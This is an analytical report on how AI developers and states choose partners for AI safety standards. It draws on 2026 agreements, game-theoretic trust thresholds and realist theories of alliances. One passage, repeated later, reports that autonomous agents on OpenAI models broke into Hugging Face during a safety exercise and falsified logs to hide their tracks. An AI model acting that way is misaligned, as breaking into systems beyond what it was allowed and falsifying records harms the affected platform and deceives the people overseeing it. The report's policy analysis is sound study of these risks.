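# Choosing AI developers or states to cooperate with on safety standards

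## What choosing a partner involves

In the autumn of 2026, Google had to decide three times whether to join others in adopting common safety rules for advanced AI. On 29 September, it and five other American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 9 November, it did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France put to governments and developers at the Élysée, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. By 4 December, it had joined the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten drafted by a foundation concerned with British-American relations (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

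Governments split in much the same way. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China did not sign in Paris, and that the United States sent its Treasury Secretary to the discussions but did not sign. France had not signed an earlier appeal, issued on 21 September, in which leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned the missing French signature in its headline.

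It is not certain which governments signed the Paris declaration, but the shorter of two published lists is probably right, at least about Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so these three could have joined in the day between the two lists. But the Dutch list may record who attended, since it consists of France and exactly the eight governments whose leaders were present according to an Élysée statement cited in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). El Balad reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary said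 Tokyo had decided not to sign because it was too early to settle on any particular approach. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions that the prime minister took part in the call but does not mention a signature.

In this report, a safety standard is an agreed rule on how developers test, secure, release, report on or halt advanced AI. A partner is a developer or state with which one agrees on such standards and whose conduct one then relies on. A frontier developer is a company that builds models among the most capable of their time.

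### Who chooses, and from whom

States have the widest choice of partners. They can cooperate with other states and with developers at home or abroad. They can also compel domestic developers by law, but can mostly only persuade foreign ones. Developers can choose among rival developers, governments and outside testers.

Safety institutes are public bodies that research and test advanced models and write guidance on them. Governments commended roughly this work in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The institutes partner with one another and with any developer that gives them access. Britain's AI Security Institute renewed its partnership with the Canadian AI Safety Institute in October 2026, and a month later British and Norwegian ministers said they intended to build closer ties between the British institute and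 its counterpart, AI Norway.

Outside evaluators, meaning private or non-profit testers and auditors, choose whose models to examine and on what terms, but they need the developer's consent to get access. The White House Accord companies undertook to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so in that case the companies choose their own auditor and presumably pay the fee.

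### Forms of cooperation, from least to most demanding

"Cooperating on safety" can mean at least five things, and a partner who is good enough for one may be a bad risk for another.

**Incident notification** requires the least of a partner. Each side promises to tell the other when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Even rivals may attempt this, as the United States and China did when they agreed in September 2026 to open such a channel. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system obliging its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China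 AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

The chooser risks exposing sensitive information. A party that reports an incident honestly reveals to its partner what its system can do and where its defences failed. Triolo thought that how long any channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect such information. A lesser risk is that a party that counts on being warned may watch less closely itself.

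The next form of cooperation is **exchange of test methods**, in which the partners show each other how they measure dangerous capabilities, without necessarily giving access to any particular model. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on frontier risks and best practice in evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* has similar language on testing and involves the two countries' cyber-security agencies.

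Evaluation methods lose value as they spread, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Questions that test whether a model will help build a biological weapon also partly reveal what that help would consist of. Nobody can take a method back once a partner has it. The Paris signatories dealt with this by promising to publish only the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, in a standard format, and to set up a public repository that might hold benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The choice of partner therefore matters mainly for what stays private, which is also the most valuable part.

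**Joint testing** means that two institutes, or an institute and a developer, examine the same model and compare results. This shows whether a method gives the same answer when different teams use it, which exchanging documents cannot show. It also requires access to the model, often before release, and the commitments of late 2026 are weaker on this point. Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations. In Paris, the developers agreed to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, which makes it easy for a reluctant developer to limit its support.

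In a joint test, the developer risks losing secrets and the institute risks its reputation. The worst loss for the developer would be the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. The institute's reputation could suffer if the developer provides a weaker version of the model, or allows three days for tests that need three weeks, because the institute would then have vouched for a model that nobody properly examined.

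**Common release thresholds** commit the parties to withhold any model that tests above a level of danger agreed in advance until adequate safeguards are in place. Stanciuc noted that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits. Its signatories promised to comply with standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, so the limits can differ between countries. The developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but they did not specify a level of danger at which they would use these mechanisms.

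The harm from trusting the wrong partner is now commercial, because a developer that holds back a model while its partner releases one loses customers and may not win them back. Developers are tempted to back out even of pledges that bind only themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that outside reviewers, who grade developers on safety for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause near stated danger thresholds. It is unclear how far this applies to mutual promises. An agreement among rivals removes one motive for backing out, the fear that the others will carry on regardless, but it adds another, because a developer that cheats gains more when its competitors have paused.

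**Inspected limits on development** are the most demanding form of cooperation. The parties cap the work itself, for instance the computing power used to train a model, and admit inspectors to verify compliance, which means checking it without relying on the partner's word. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was quoted in The Straits Times as saying that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The closest arrangement among companies is the White House Accord. Its signatories agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire auditors, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. But the auditors are to monitor the safety of models, and the accord's milestones do not cap what a company may build.

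A party that honours an agreed limit while its partner secretly exceeds it can fall behind permanently. For a state, falling behind means losing security, which it will weigh quite differently from losing revenue. Inspection also has a drawback even when everyone is honest, because the inspectors see the data centres.

The later forms depend on the earlier ones, since a common threshold means little unless the parties measure danger the same way. Incident notification can work without the others, which helps explain why parties who agree on little else start with it.

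### Trustworthiness, danger and usefulness

People who argue about whom to work with often run three properties together.

*Trustworthiness* is the probability that a partner keeps an agreement when it would benefit from breaking it. Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that a partner will keep one that requires a large sacrifice. This condition also makes trustworthiness depend on both the partner and the agreement. The same developer might report incidents 95% of the time but honour a release threshold only half the time.

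*Danger* is the harm an actor could do, weighted by how likely it is to do it, whether intentionally or through carelessness. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Carelessness could explain this even if OpenAI intended no harm. Both companies later signed the Paris Call, which suggests that Hugging Face did not see the danger OpenAI had posed to it as a reason to refuse a common agreement.

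A partner's *usefulness* is how much it would reduce total expected harm to everyone by keeping the agreement. This depends on what the partner could limit or teach, and on how many others would follow its example. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* addressed usefulness when it questioned how effective the Paris Call could be without the United States and China.

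A small example shows how the three can differ. An institute has three candidates and can make an agreement with one of them. The figures are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Candidate | Keeps the agreement when breaking it pays | Harm it could do | Chance that it does it | Danger | Fall in expected harm if it keeps the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, careful developer | 80% | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
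| Market leader | 50% | 200 | 1% | 2 | 3 |
| Hurried challenger | 90% | 100 | 5% | 5 | 2 |

Each column ranks a different candidate first. The small developer is the least dangerous. The challenger is the most trustworthy, perhaps because a strict regulator at home punishes broken agreements, though it is careless about everything the agreement does not cover. The market leader is the most useful, because the agreement would halve its danger from 2 to 1 and other developers would copy its testing, which would reduce the danger from them by a total of 2.

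Multiplying trustworthiness by usefulness gives 0.04 for the small developer, 1.5 for the leader and 1.8 for the challenger, so by this measure the institute should approach the challenger, the most dangerous candidate. The measure is crude because it leaves out what the institute loses when a partner cheats. That loss may be slight if the agreement is about reporting incidents, but it could cancel out the whole gain if the institute has to hand over its best test methods first.

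### Realism, and how far it fits companies

Realism, one of the main schools of thought in international relations, offers a bleak explanation of why partners break their word. Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states. No court can force a great power to keep a treaty, so each state puts its own security first. A state also cannot see another's plans or know who will govern there in ten years, so it judges the other more by what it could do than by what it says. When one state buys weapons for defence, its neighbour sees preparation for attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe though neither wanted this. States are wary even of agreements that benefit both sides, because the side that gains more may later use its advantage to gain power over the other. Realists still expect states to cooperate, but only for about as long as their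 interests coincide.

Much of this carries over to frontier developers. They race one another, they guard their plans as trade secrets, and their safety agreements of autumn 2026 rest largely on goodwill. The White House Accord is voluntary, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Paris Call declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

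Companies, unlike states, are subject to courts and governments, so the assumption of anarchy does not carry over to them. Two developers can write a safety standard into a contract and sue to enforce it, a legislature can turn a voluntary standard into law, and a regulator with the right powers can demand documents and enter buildings. A company's intentions are also easier to learn than a state's, since staff change employers and can report wrongdoing. The governments that signed in Paris promised secure channels for those who report it. The law can also hinder cooperation, because competition authorities may object when rivals agree to hold back a product, whatever their reason.

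A developer's home government can also overrule the developer's promises to others. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A foreign institute that agrees on standards with an American developer therefore also depends on the US government, and no court has authority over both governments if the US government changes its position.

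## How much trust cooperation needs

Nobody can be certain that a partner will keep an agreement, so anyone choosing a partner has to decide how much confidence is enough. They can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to calculate this from what each side stands to gain and lose.

Suppose two developers have agreed not to release models above a common threshold, and each has a model above it. Each can comply, or cheat by releasing its model. The table uses invented figures, in arbitrary units, to show what each outcome is worth to one developer. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

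| | The other complies | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 10 | 0 |
| It cheats | 6 | 3 |

Cheating a partner that complies with a safety agreement brings in extra customers for a while, but it also ends an agreement that protects both developers, so it is worth less than joint compliance. A developer that is sure the other will comply therefore has no reason to cheat. But complying alone is the worst result, so a developer that expects the other to cheat will cheat too. Two developers that would both rather comply can end up cheating each other because neither trusts the other enough. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

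Replacing the 6 in the table with 12 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer does best by cheating a partner that complies. Cheating then gives a developer more whatever the other does (12 rather than 10 if the other complies, 3 rather than 0 if it cheats), so both cheat and get 3, although both would prefer the 10 they would get by complying. Reassurance can prevent cheating in the assurance game, where a developer cheats only out of fear that the other will, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would cheat even a partner it trusted completely.

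### Calculating the trust threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the other developer complies. Complying is worth 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, or 10*p* on average. Cheating is worth 6 with probability *p* and 3 with probability 1 − *p*. Complying is at least as good when

10*p* ≥ 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

10*p* ≥ 3*p* + 3

*p* ≥ 3/7, or about 0.43.

This is the trust threshold, the probability of the other side's compliance above which cooperating beats not cooperating. A side that complies loses 3 if the other cheats (0 instead of 3) and gains 4 if the other also complies (10 instead of 6). The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43. Because this is below one half, it can make sense to cooperate with a partner that will probably cheat.

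Verification can lower it. Suppose inspectors discover cheating early, so that the developer that complied can release its own model before it loses most of its customers. Complying alone is then worth 2 instead of 0, and the condition becomes

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

5*p* ≥ 1

*p* ≥ 0.20.

Cooperation now requires less than half as much reliability from the partner, even though the partner is no more honest than before. This matters to anyone choosing partners from a ranking, because a ranking orders the candidates but doesn't show how reliable a partner must be. Suppose candidate A would comply with probability 0.35 and candidate B with probability 0.25.

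| Candidate | Cooperating without verification | Cooperating with verification | Not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.35) | 3.50 | 4.80 | 4.05 |
| B (0.25) | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

A ranks above B, but without verification both fall short of 0.43, so the chooser should cooperate with neither. With verification, both exceed 0.20 and either is acceptable. Cooperating with B under verification is worth more than cooperating with A without it (4.00 versus 3.50). A chooser with a limited budget may therefore get more from inspection than from finding out which candidate is slightly more reliable, though the table doesn't include the cost of inspection.

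The probability *p* also has to account for the partner's doubts about the chooser. Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of preferring joint compliance, but a developer with that preference has only a 60% chance of trusting the chooser enough to act on it. The probability that the developer complies is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, just below the first threshold, even though the developer is probably honest. Reassuring the developer might help more than investigating it further.

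No amount of trust is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. With 12 in place of 6, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 3, which is impossible for a probability, and softening the loss of the side that complies does not change this. Inspection must also remove the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch cheating in time to call off the agreement, both sides fall back to 3. A cheat that expects this to happen half the time can expect an average of 7.5 instead of 12. That is less than the 10 from joint compliance, so the game becomes an assurance game with a threshold of 0.375. In this example, any detection rate above 22% is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

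### When a gesture builds trust

These calculations treat *p* as given, but a partner can act to raise it. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives the standard account of how states do this, and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* extends it. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In his model, each side is either honest, with the preferences of the assurance game, or a cheat, with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Each side knows its own preferences but can only guess the other's.

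Players revise their guesses by Bayes's rule, which compares how likely each type was to do what the other side just did. Suppose a chooser thinks there is a 35% chance that a developer is honest, and the developer then makes some friendly gesture. If 90% of honest developers would make it but so would 80% of cheats, the chance that this one is honest becomes

(0.35 × 0.9) / (0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.8), or about 0.38.

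That barely changes the estimate. If only 10% of cheats would have made the gesture, the same calculation gives 0.83. A gesture that both types make equally often doesn't change the estimate, however generous it looks. Political scientists call an act a costly signal if an actor intending to cheat would lose too much by imitating it.

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why trustworthy players would be more willing. Both types lose the same amount when a partner exploits them, but only untrustworthy players give up a gain when they don't exploit their partner.

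The players in the model meet twice, and the first meeting has *a* times the stakes of the second, where *a* can be more or less than 1. Yoder and Haynes used payoffs in the ratio 3, 2, 1, 0. An honest player gets 3 from joint cooperation and 2 from cheating a cooperator, while a cheat gets 2 from joint cooperation and 3 from cheating a cooperator. Either type gets 1 if neither player cooperates and 0 if it cooperates alone. Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is honest.

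If honest players cooperate at the first meeting and cheats do not, an honest player expects to earn *a* there by cooperating and 4*a*/3 by refusing, so cooperating lowers its expected earnings by *a*/3. But there is a one in three chance that the other player is honest too, in which case both would cooperate at the second meeting and get 3 each instead of 1. That is an expected gain of 2/3, so an honest player will cooperate at the first meeting as long as *a* is no more than 2.

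A cheat that imitates the honest player at the first meeting expects 2*a*/3 there, instead of the 5*a*/3 it could have had. It gives up *a*, three times what the honest player gives up. Its expected gain from cheating a trusting partner at the second meeting is also 2/3, so it imitates the honest player only if *a* is below 2/3.

Cooperation at the first meeting therefore identifies an honest player when *a* lies between 2/3 and 2. Below that range, cheats also cooperate to seem honest, and above it, honest players are too afraid to cooperate. Kydd concluded in 2005 that honest players can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other at the start. This is correct within the model, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. If each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is honest, the range runs from 0.20 to 0.25, and real negotiators could hardly set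 the stakes that precisely.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that real states find such a range. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played it for money in a Purdue University laboratory. As predicted, honest players' share of the friendly openings rose with the stakes, from less than 60% at the lowest to nearly 85% at the highest, so an opening was better evidence of honesty when the stakes were higher. Pairs of honest players were most likely to cooperate at the second meeting when the stakes at the first had been middling.

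But players cooperated far less than the model predicts. The model predicts that every honest pair would cooperate in 14 of the 18 conditions, but the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40% across all levels of initial trust, and at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, between 60% and 80% of honest pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. Much of this failure to cooperate was due to unwarranted pessimism. In one high-trust condition, opening with cooperation was worth $0.91 on average and refusing was worth $0.65, yet players often refused in situations like this. Those who refused also changed their minds less when the other side cooperated, and were worse at guessing its type.

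Officials who negotiate for a living may do better than students playing an abstract game. If they do not, they will tend to reject partners they should accept. Calculating a trust threshold explicitly is one way to notice this mistake.

### Policies, test access and halted training runs

Publishing a safety policy is the easiest way for a developer to signal a commitment to safety, but it is also the weakest evidence of that commitment. A policy takes little effort to write and pleases regulators and customers, so a developer that means to ignore it has almost as much reason to publish it as one that means to follow it.

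A policy can still be evidence of a developer's or state's intentions if breaking it would bring a serious penalty. A public promise can create that penalty because the promiser's reputation suffers if it breaks its word. International relations scholars call this tying hands. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could use such promises to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that the penalty must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking the promise. Otherwise, such a government would make the promise, wait until it had the technology, and then break it. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. A developer's customers may be equally forgiving if the broken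 promise gets them a better model. Several developers have already weakened their pledges to pause.

Markets might impose a heavier penalty than voters. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article on international cooperation, argues that a leader's mere statement of intent can be credible when businesses make costly enough adjustments because they expect cooperation. Something similar might happen in AI if insurers and large customers signed long contracts that depended on a developer's release threshold. A developer that broke its policy would then lose those contracts, so it would have much more to lose than if no one had relied on the policy.

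Access for outside evaluators is better evidence because a cheat has more to lose by granting it. Any developer that grants it gives up staff time and risks leaks, but a cheat also risks exposure. How much the access shows depends on its terms. Almost any developer would let evaluators test a model that is already on sale, but a cheat would be much more reluctant to let them examine unreleased models and training records, choose their own tests and publish the results. Such access also works as verification, so it can both raise the estimate of *p* and lower the threshold. Together, these changes might be enough for a candidate at 0.35 to pass.

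A halted training run is stronger evidence of a developer's honesty if its rivals have also stopped. Halting looks like the most convincing of these gestures because the developer gives up time and expensive computing power, but a cheat might accept that loss while its rivals carry on if it hoped for a larger gain later. In Kydd's model, cooperating with a partner that does not reciprocate hurts an honest player and a cheat equally. They differ only when the partner cooperates, because the honest player then gains by joining in and the cheat gives up its best opportunity. A cheat would therefore have the most to gain by restarting its run while its rivals' runs were halted.

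Kydd's historical example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured the West in the late 1980s, partly through unilateral steps to disengage from Europe. These steps were evidence of his intentions even if the West did not immediately reciprocate, because they gave up something that an expansionist would have wanted to keep but a leader concerned with security could spare. A unilateral halt to AI development lacks this advantage because it gives up time and computing power, which are useful to every developer.

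How much outsiders can learn from a halt also depends on how important the run was. A developer that intends to cheat loses little by stopping a minor run, and even an honest one may refuse to stop a run that its survival depends on. Outsiders also have to rule out other explanations, such as that the run was already failing or that the work continues in another data centre, and they may be unable to do so unless evaluators have access.

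Any of these gestures can lose its value later. Patell and Guest describe two ways this happens between states. When a state grows more powerful, its behavior while rivals could still restrain it becomes weaker evidence of how it will act once they cannot, and a financial penalty that seems heavy today may become trivial. A state's intentions can also change, because new people take office or current officials change their minds. Both problems apply to developers, which replace their executives and can gain a large lead over competitors. An agreement that relies on an old gesture therefore needs a way to check whether the partner's situation has changed.

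### Racing to superintelligence

Whether states could agree not to race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) depends largely on which of the two games they are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are in the assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first.

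They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected the other side to gain a decisive advantage might attack data centres and chip factories to prevent it, and could see even a limited war as the lesser evil. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

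In their model, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing against a state that holds back is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument in the text only works with the figures in this order.) A state should hold back when

10*p* ≥ 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

*p* ≥ 1/9, or about 0.11.

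So a state could rationally hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but they argue more generally that the necessary probability falls as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with a joint race. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

Katzke and Futerman are also fairly optimistic about verification. Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they note that arms-control inspections often fail because they reveal military secrets along with compliance. They think this problem would defeat any treaty on AI in general, since civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish, because it would need enormous data centres that other states can observe from outside. They acknowledge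 that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

The most serious objection is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who expects to win it safely. Suppose a state values a safe victory at 20, joint restraint at 10 and a failed attempt at 0. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning safely against a restrained rival, racing is worth 12 to it, so it will race however much it trusts its rival. On the same scale, Katzke and Futerman's figure of 2 implies only a 10% chance of winning safely.

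They reply that nobody who accepts the case for racing can justify such confidence. To win safely, a state must avoid a war, keep control of the system and prevent whoever runs it from seizing power at home. A larger and more sudden advantage makes each of these harder. If the advantage were smaller and more gradual, rivals could keep up, and there would be no decisive victory to race for. They also assume that states want security rather than domination, which would make a safe victory worth no more than joint restraint.

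This is a good answer to someone who wants to race purely for survival, but it does not justify a threshold as low as 0.11. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state sees a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% risk that its rival will build it if the state does not. The state counts both outcomes as total defeat, so it builds. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that its rival would too. If building also carried a 15% risk of war (an invented figure), the threshold would fall to about 77%, which makes restraint the better choice in this case but still requires a great deal of trust. The threshold gets close to 0.11 only if racing is nearly as bad as losing the race.

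The reply also depends on what governments and developers believe. A developer that is wrongly convinced it can control its system will behave like one of Kydd's cheats, even if it means no harm. Because it does not doubt its rivals, their assurances will not change its mind, but evidence that its control methods fail might. Joint testing could therefore make cooperation possible by lowering a partner's confidence in its own technology, even without raising its trust in others.

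## The case for siding with the less dangerous party

With a trust threshold, a chooser can decide whether one particular partner is reliable enough. That is less help when every candidate has a poor record and working with nobody also looks bad. Diplomats in this position have often sided with whichever candidate was less dangerous. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. No candidate is fully trustworthy.
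2. Acting alone is worse than an imperfect partnership.
3. The chooser can order the candidates by danger.
4. Helping the less dangerous candidate reduces total danger.
5. The candidate that receives help will not become the greater danger.

A chooser who accepts all five should side with the less dangerous candidate. Siding here means agreeing on standards with that candidate and giving it something in return, such as test methods, a public endorsement or computing power. The argument is attractive because it applies even when both candidates are bad, as long as one is better than the other.

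### Whether the chooser needs a partner

Few people would dispute that no candidate is fully trustworthy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anyone who accepts this premise won't wait for a perfect partner, but still needs a way to choose among imperfect ones.

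The claim that acting alone is worse than an imperfect partnership is more doubtful. Acting alone is better by definition below the trust threshold, and above it, the comparison depends on what the chooser could do alone. A safety institute can do little without a developer's consent, but a government with a large domestic market can write a standard into law.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, pointed out in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for products such as drugs and aircraft out of self-interest. Their regulators only later began to consult each other and harmonise the rules, and he expected the same of AI. The comparison works for models sold in the country that sets the standard, but officials who can stop an unsafe drug at the border can't stop a model that way when it attacks their computer networks from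 abroad. A government therefore probably does need partners against dangers that originate elsewhere.

The chooser could also negotiate with several candidates at once, or with the most dangerous one. Either might be better than siding with the safer candidate, even if isolation is not.

### Ordering candidates by danger

The best-known account of what makes a state threatening comes from the American political scientist Stephen Walt, who developed it in a 1985 article and in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Walt argued that states balance against threat, whereas other realists had held that they balance against power by allying against the strongest state. In his account, threat has four components: aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War even though the United States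 was the stronger superpower. The Soviet Union was nearer, had large armies suited to invasion, and seemed more aggressive.

| Component | Between states | With an AI developer or an AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Population, industry, armed forces | Computing power, money, researchers, best model |
| Proximity | Distance between territories | How much of the chooser's economy and government already runs on the actor's models |
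| Offensive capability | Forces that can seize territory | Ability to break into networks, help make biological weapons or run many autonomous agents |
| Intentions | Signs of aggression | Stated aims, past conduct, and the wishes of owners or rulers |

Computing power is the easiest part of aggregate power to count, but the count can mislead. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and defend their advantage in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the paper's estimate that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic accepted that Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, partly because they use smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres. Anyone who compared possible partners by counting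 only Chinese-made chips would badly underrate the Chinese developers. Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain from tighter controls, so its figures deserve some caution.

Distance matters little for software, so the closest equivalent to proximity is exposure. A developer whose models already run a country's hospitals can harm that country faster than one whose models nobody there uses. But exposure often comes with some control, since a domestic developer, unlike a neighbouring army, has to obey the chooser's courts.

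Offensive capability is harder to judge in AI than in conventional arms because skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Walt's treatment of intentions needs the largest change. He could leave out carelessness because armies rarely invade by accident, but AI agents can attack targets that nobody chose, as agents running on OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. An AI version of the theory therefore needs to include how well an actor controls what it builds as a fifth component.

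Walt gave no formula for combining the components, and he held that nobody can know in advance which will matter most in a given case. Two well-informed people can therefore rank the same candidates differently without either being wrong.

Which party is more dangerous also depends on the kind of harm. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for him as the head of one. He based the ranking on access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression, which overlap with Walt's aggregate power and intentions. If the actors were ranked by how likely they are to cause an accident, AI companies would probably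 come first, because they train the most capable models and use them before anyone else does.

### A careful leader and a careless follower

The hardest comparison is between a careful developer at the frontier and a careless one a year behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of progress multiplies the harm a developer could do by five, so the leader could do 100 units of harm and the follower 20. If the chance of doing that harm in a given year is 2% for the leader and 8% for the follower, multiplying harm by probability gives the leader a danger of 2.0 and the follower 1.6, so the careful developer is more dangerous.

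In general, the follower is more dangerous than the leader only if its carelessness exceeds the leader's by a larger factor than the leader's capability exceeds its own. Here, the follower would have to be more than five times as careless as the leader. But if it narrows the gap to six months, its possible harm rises to about 45 and its danger to 3.6, and it becomes the more dangerous of the two although neither developer has changed its habits.

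The strongest argument for the leader is that it gives everyone else time to prepare. By the time the follower reaches a dangerous capability, the leader may have shown how to defend against it. If that halves the damage the follower could do, the follower's danger falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Without the leader, society would first encounter each new capability when a careless developer built it. Amodei has long defended Anthropic on similar grounds. He describes a middle way between building recklessly fast and leaving the technology to authoritarian powers, and hopes to make developers compete on safety.

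This defence fails on the figures above because the leader adds 2.0 to the total and removes only 0.8. It would succeed if the leader's yearly chance of causing the harm were 0.5%, because the leader would then add only 0.5. The leader therefore has to be very careful in absolute terms, not just more careful than its rivals.

Kenneth Waltz, whose realist theory Walt set out to refine, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states free to choose will join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one threatens them. They are also safer and more valued on the weaker side, provided that the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. Applied to the two developers, this argument favors helping the careless one instead.

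Those who mainly fear the abuse of power have some reason to follow Waltz's advice, since a leader with a close rival can't easily dictate terms to customers or governments. The advice is poor for those who mainly fear accidents. A strong army may deter another army, but one developer's strength does nothing to stop another developer's model from getting out of control. If an institute helped the follower catch up completely, the follower's danger would also rise from 1.6 to 8.

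Both theories also describe what states usually do, and scholars dispute whether that description is accurate. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing is the most common response to a threat, and the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that states often join the stronger side for profit. Customers and investors seem at least as likely to back the leading AI developer, so a chooser that also backs it may be helping a developer that doesn't need the help.

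### Help that adds to the danger

Whether helping the less dangerous candidate reduces total danger depends on the kind of help. In the earlier example of the careful leader and the careless follower, the total danger is 3.6. Suppose a chooser backs the leader for its habits despite its greater capability. If the chooser shares test methods that halve the leader's chance of causing harm, the leader's danger falls to 1.0 and the total to 2.6.

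If it provides computing power that puts the leader another six months ahead, the leader could do about 224 units of harm, which raises its danger to 4.5 and the total to 6.1. Even if the follower went out of business as a result, the remaining 4.5 would exceed the original total. An endorsement falls in between, because a developer with a safety institute's approval can attract more customers and use the revenue to buy chips.

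The candidate left out may also react. Suppose the follower sees its rival gain official support and cuts corners to keep up, which raises its yearly chance of causing harm from 8% to 12%. Its danger rises to 2.4, and the total falls only from 3.6 to 3.4, even though the chooser gave the leader only safety methods. Realists call this kind of reaction between states the security dilemma.

### Partners that outgrow their helpers

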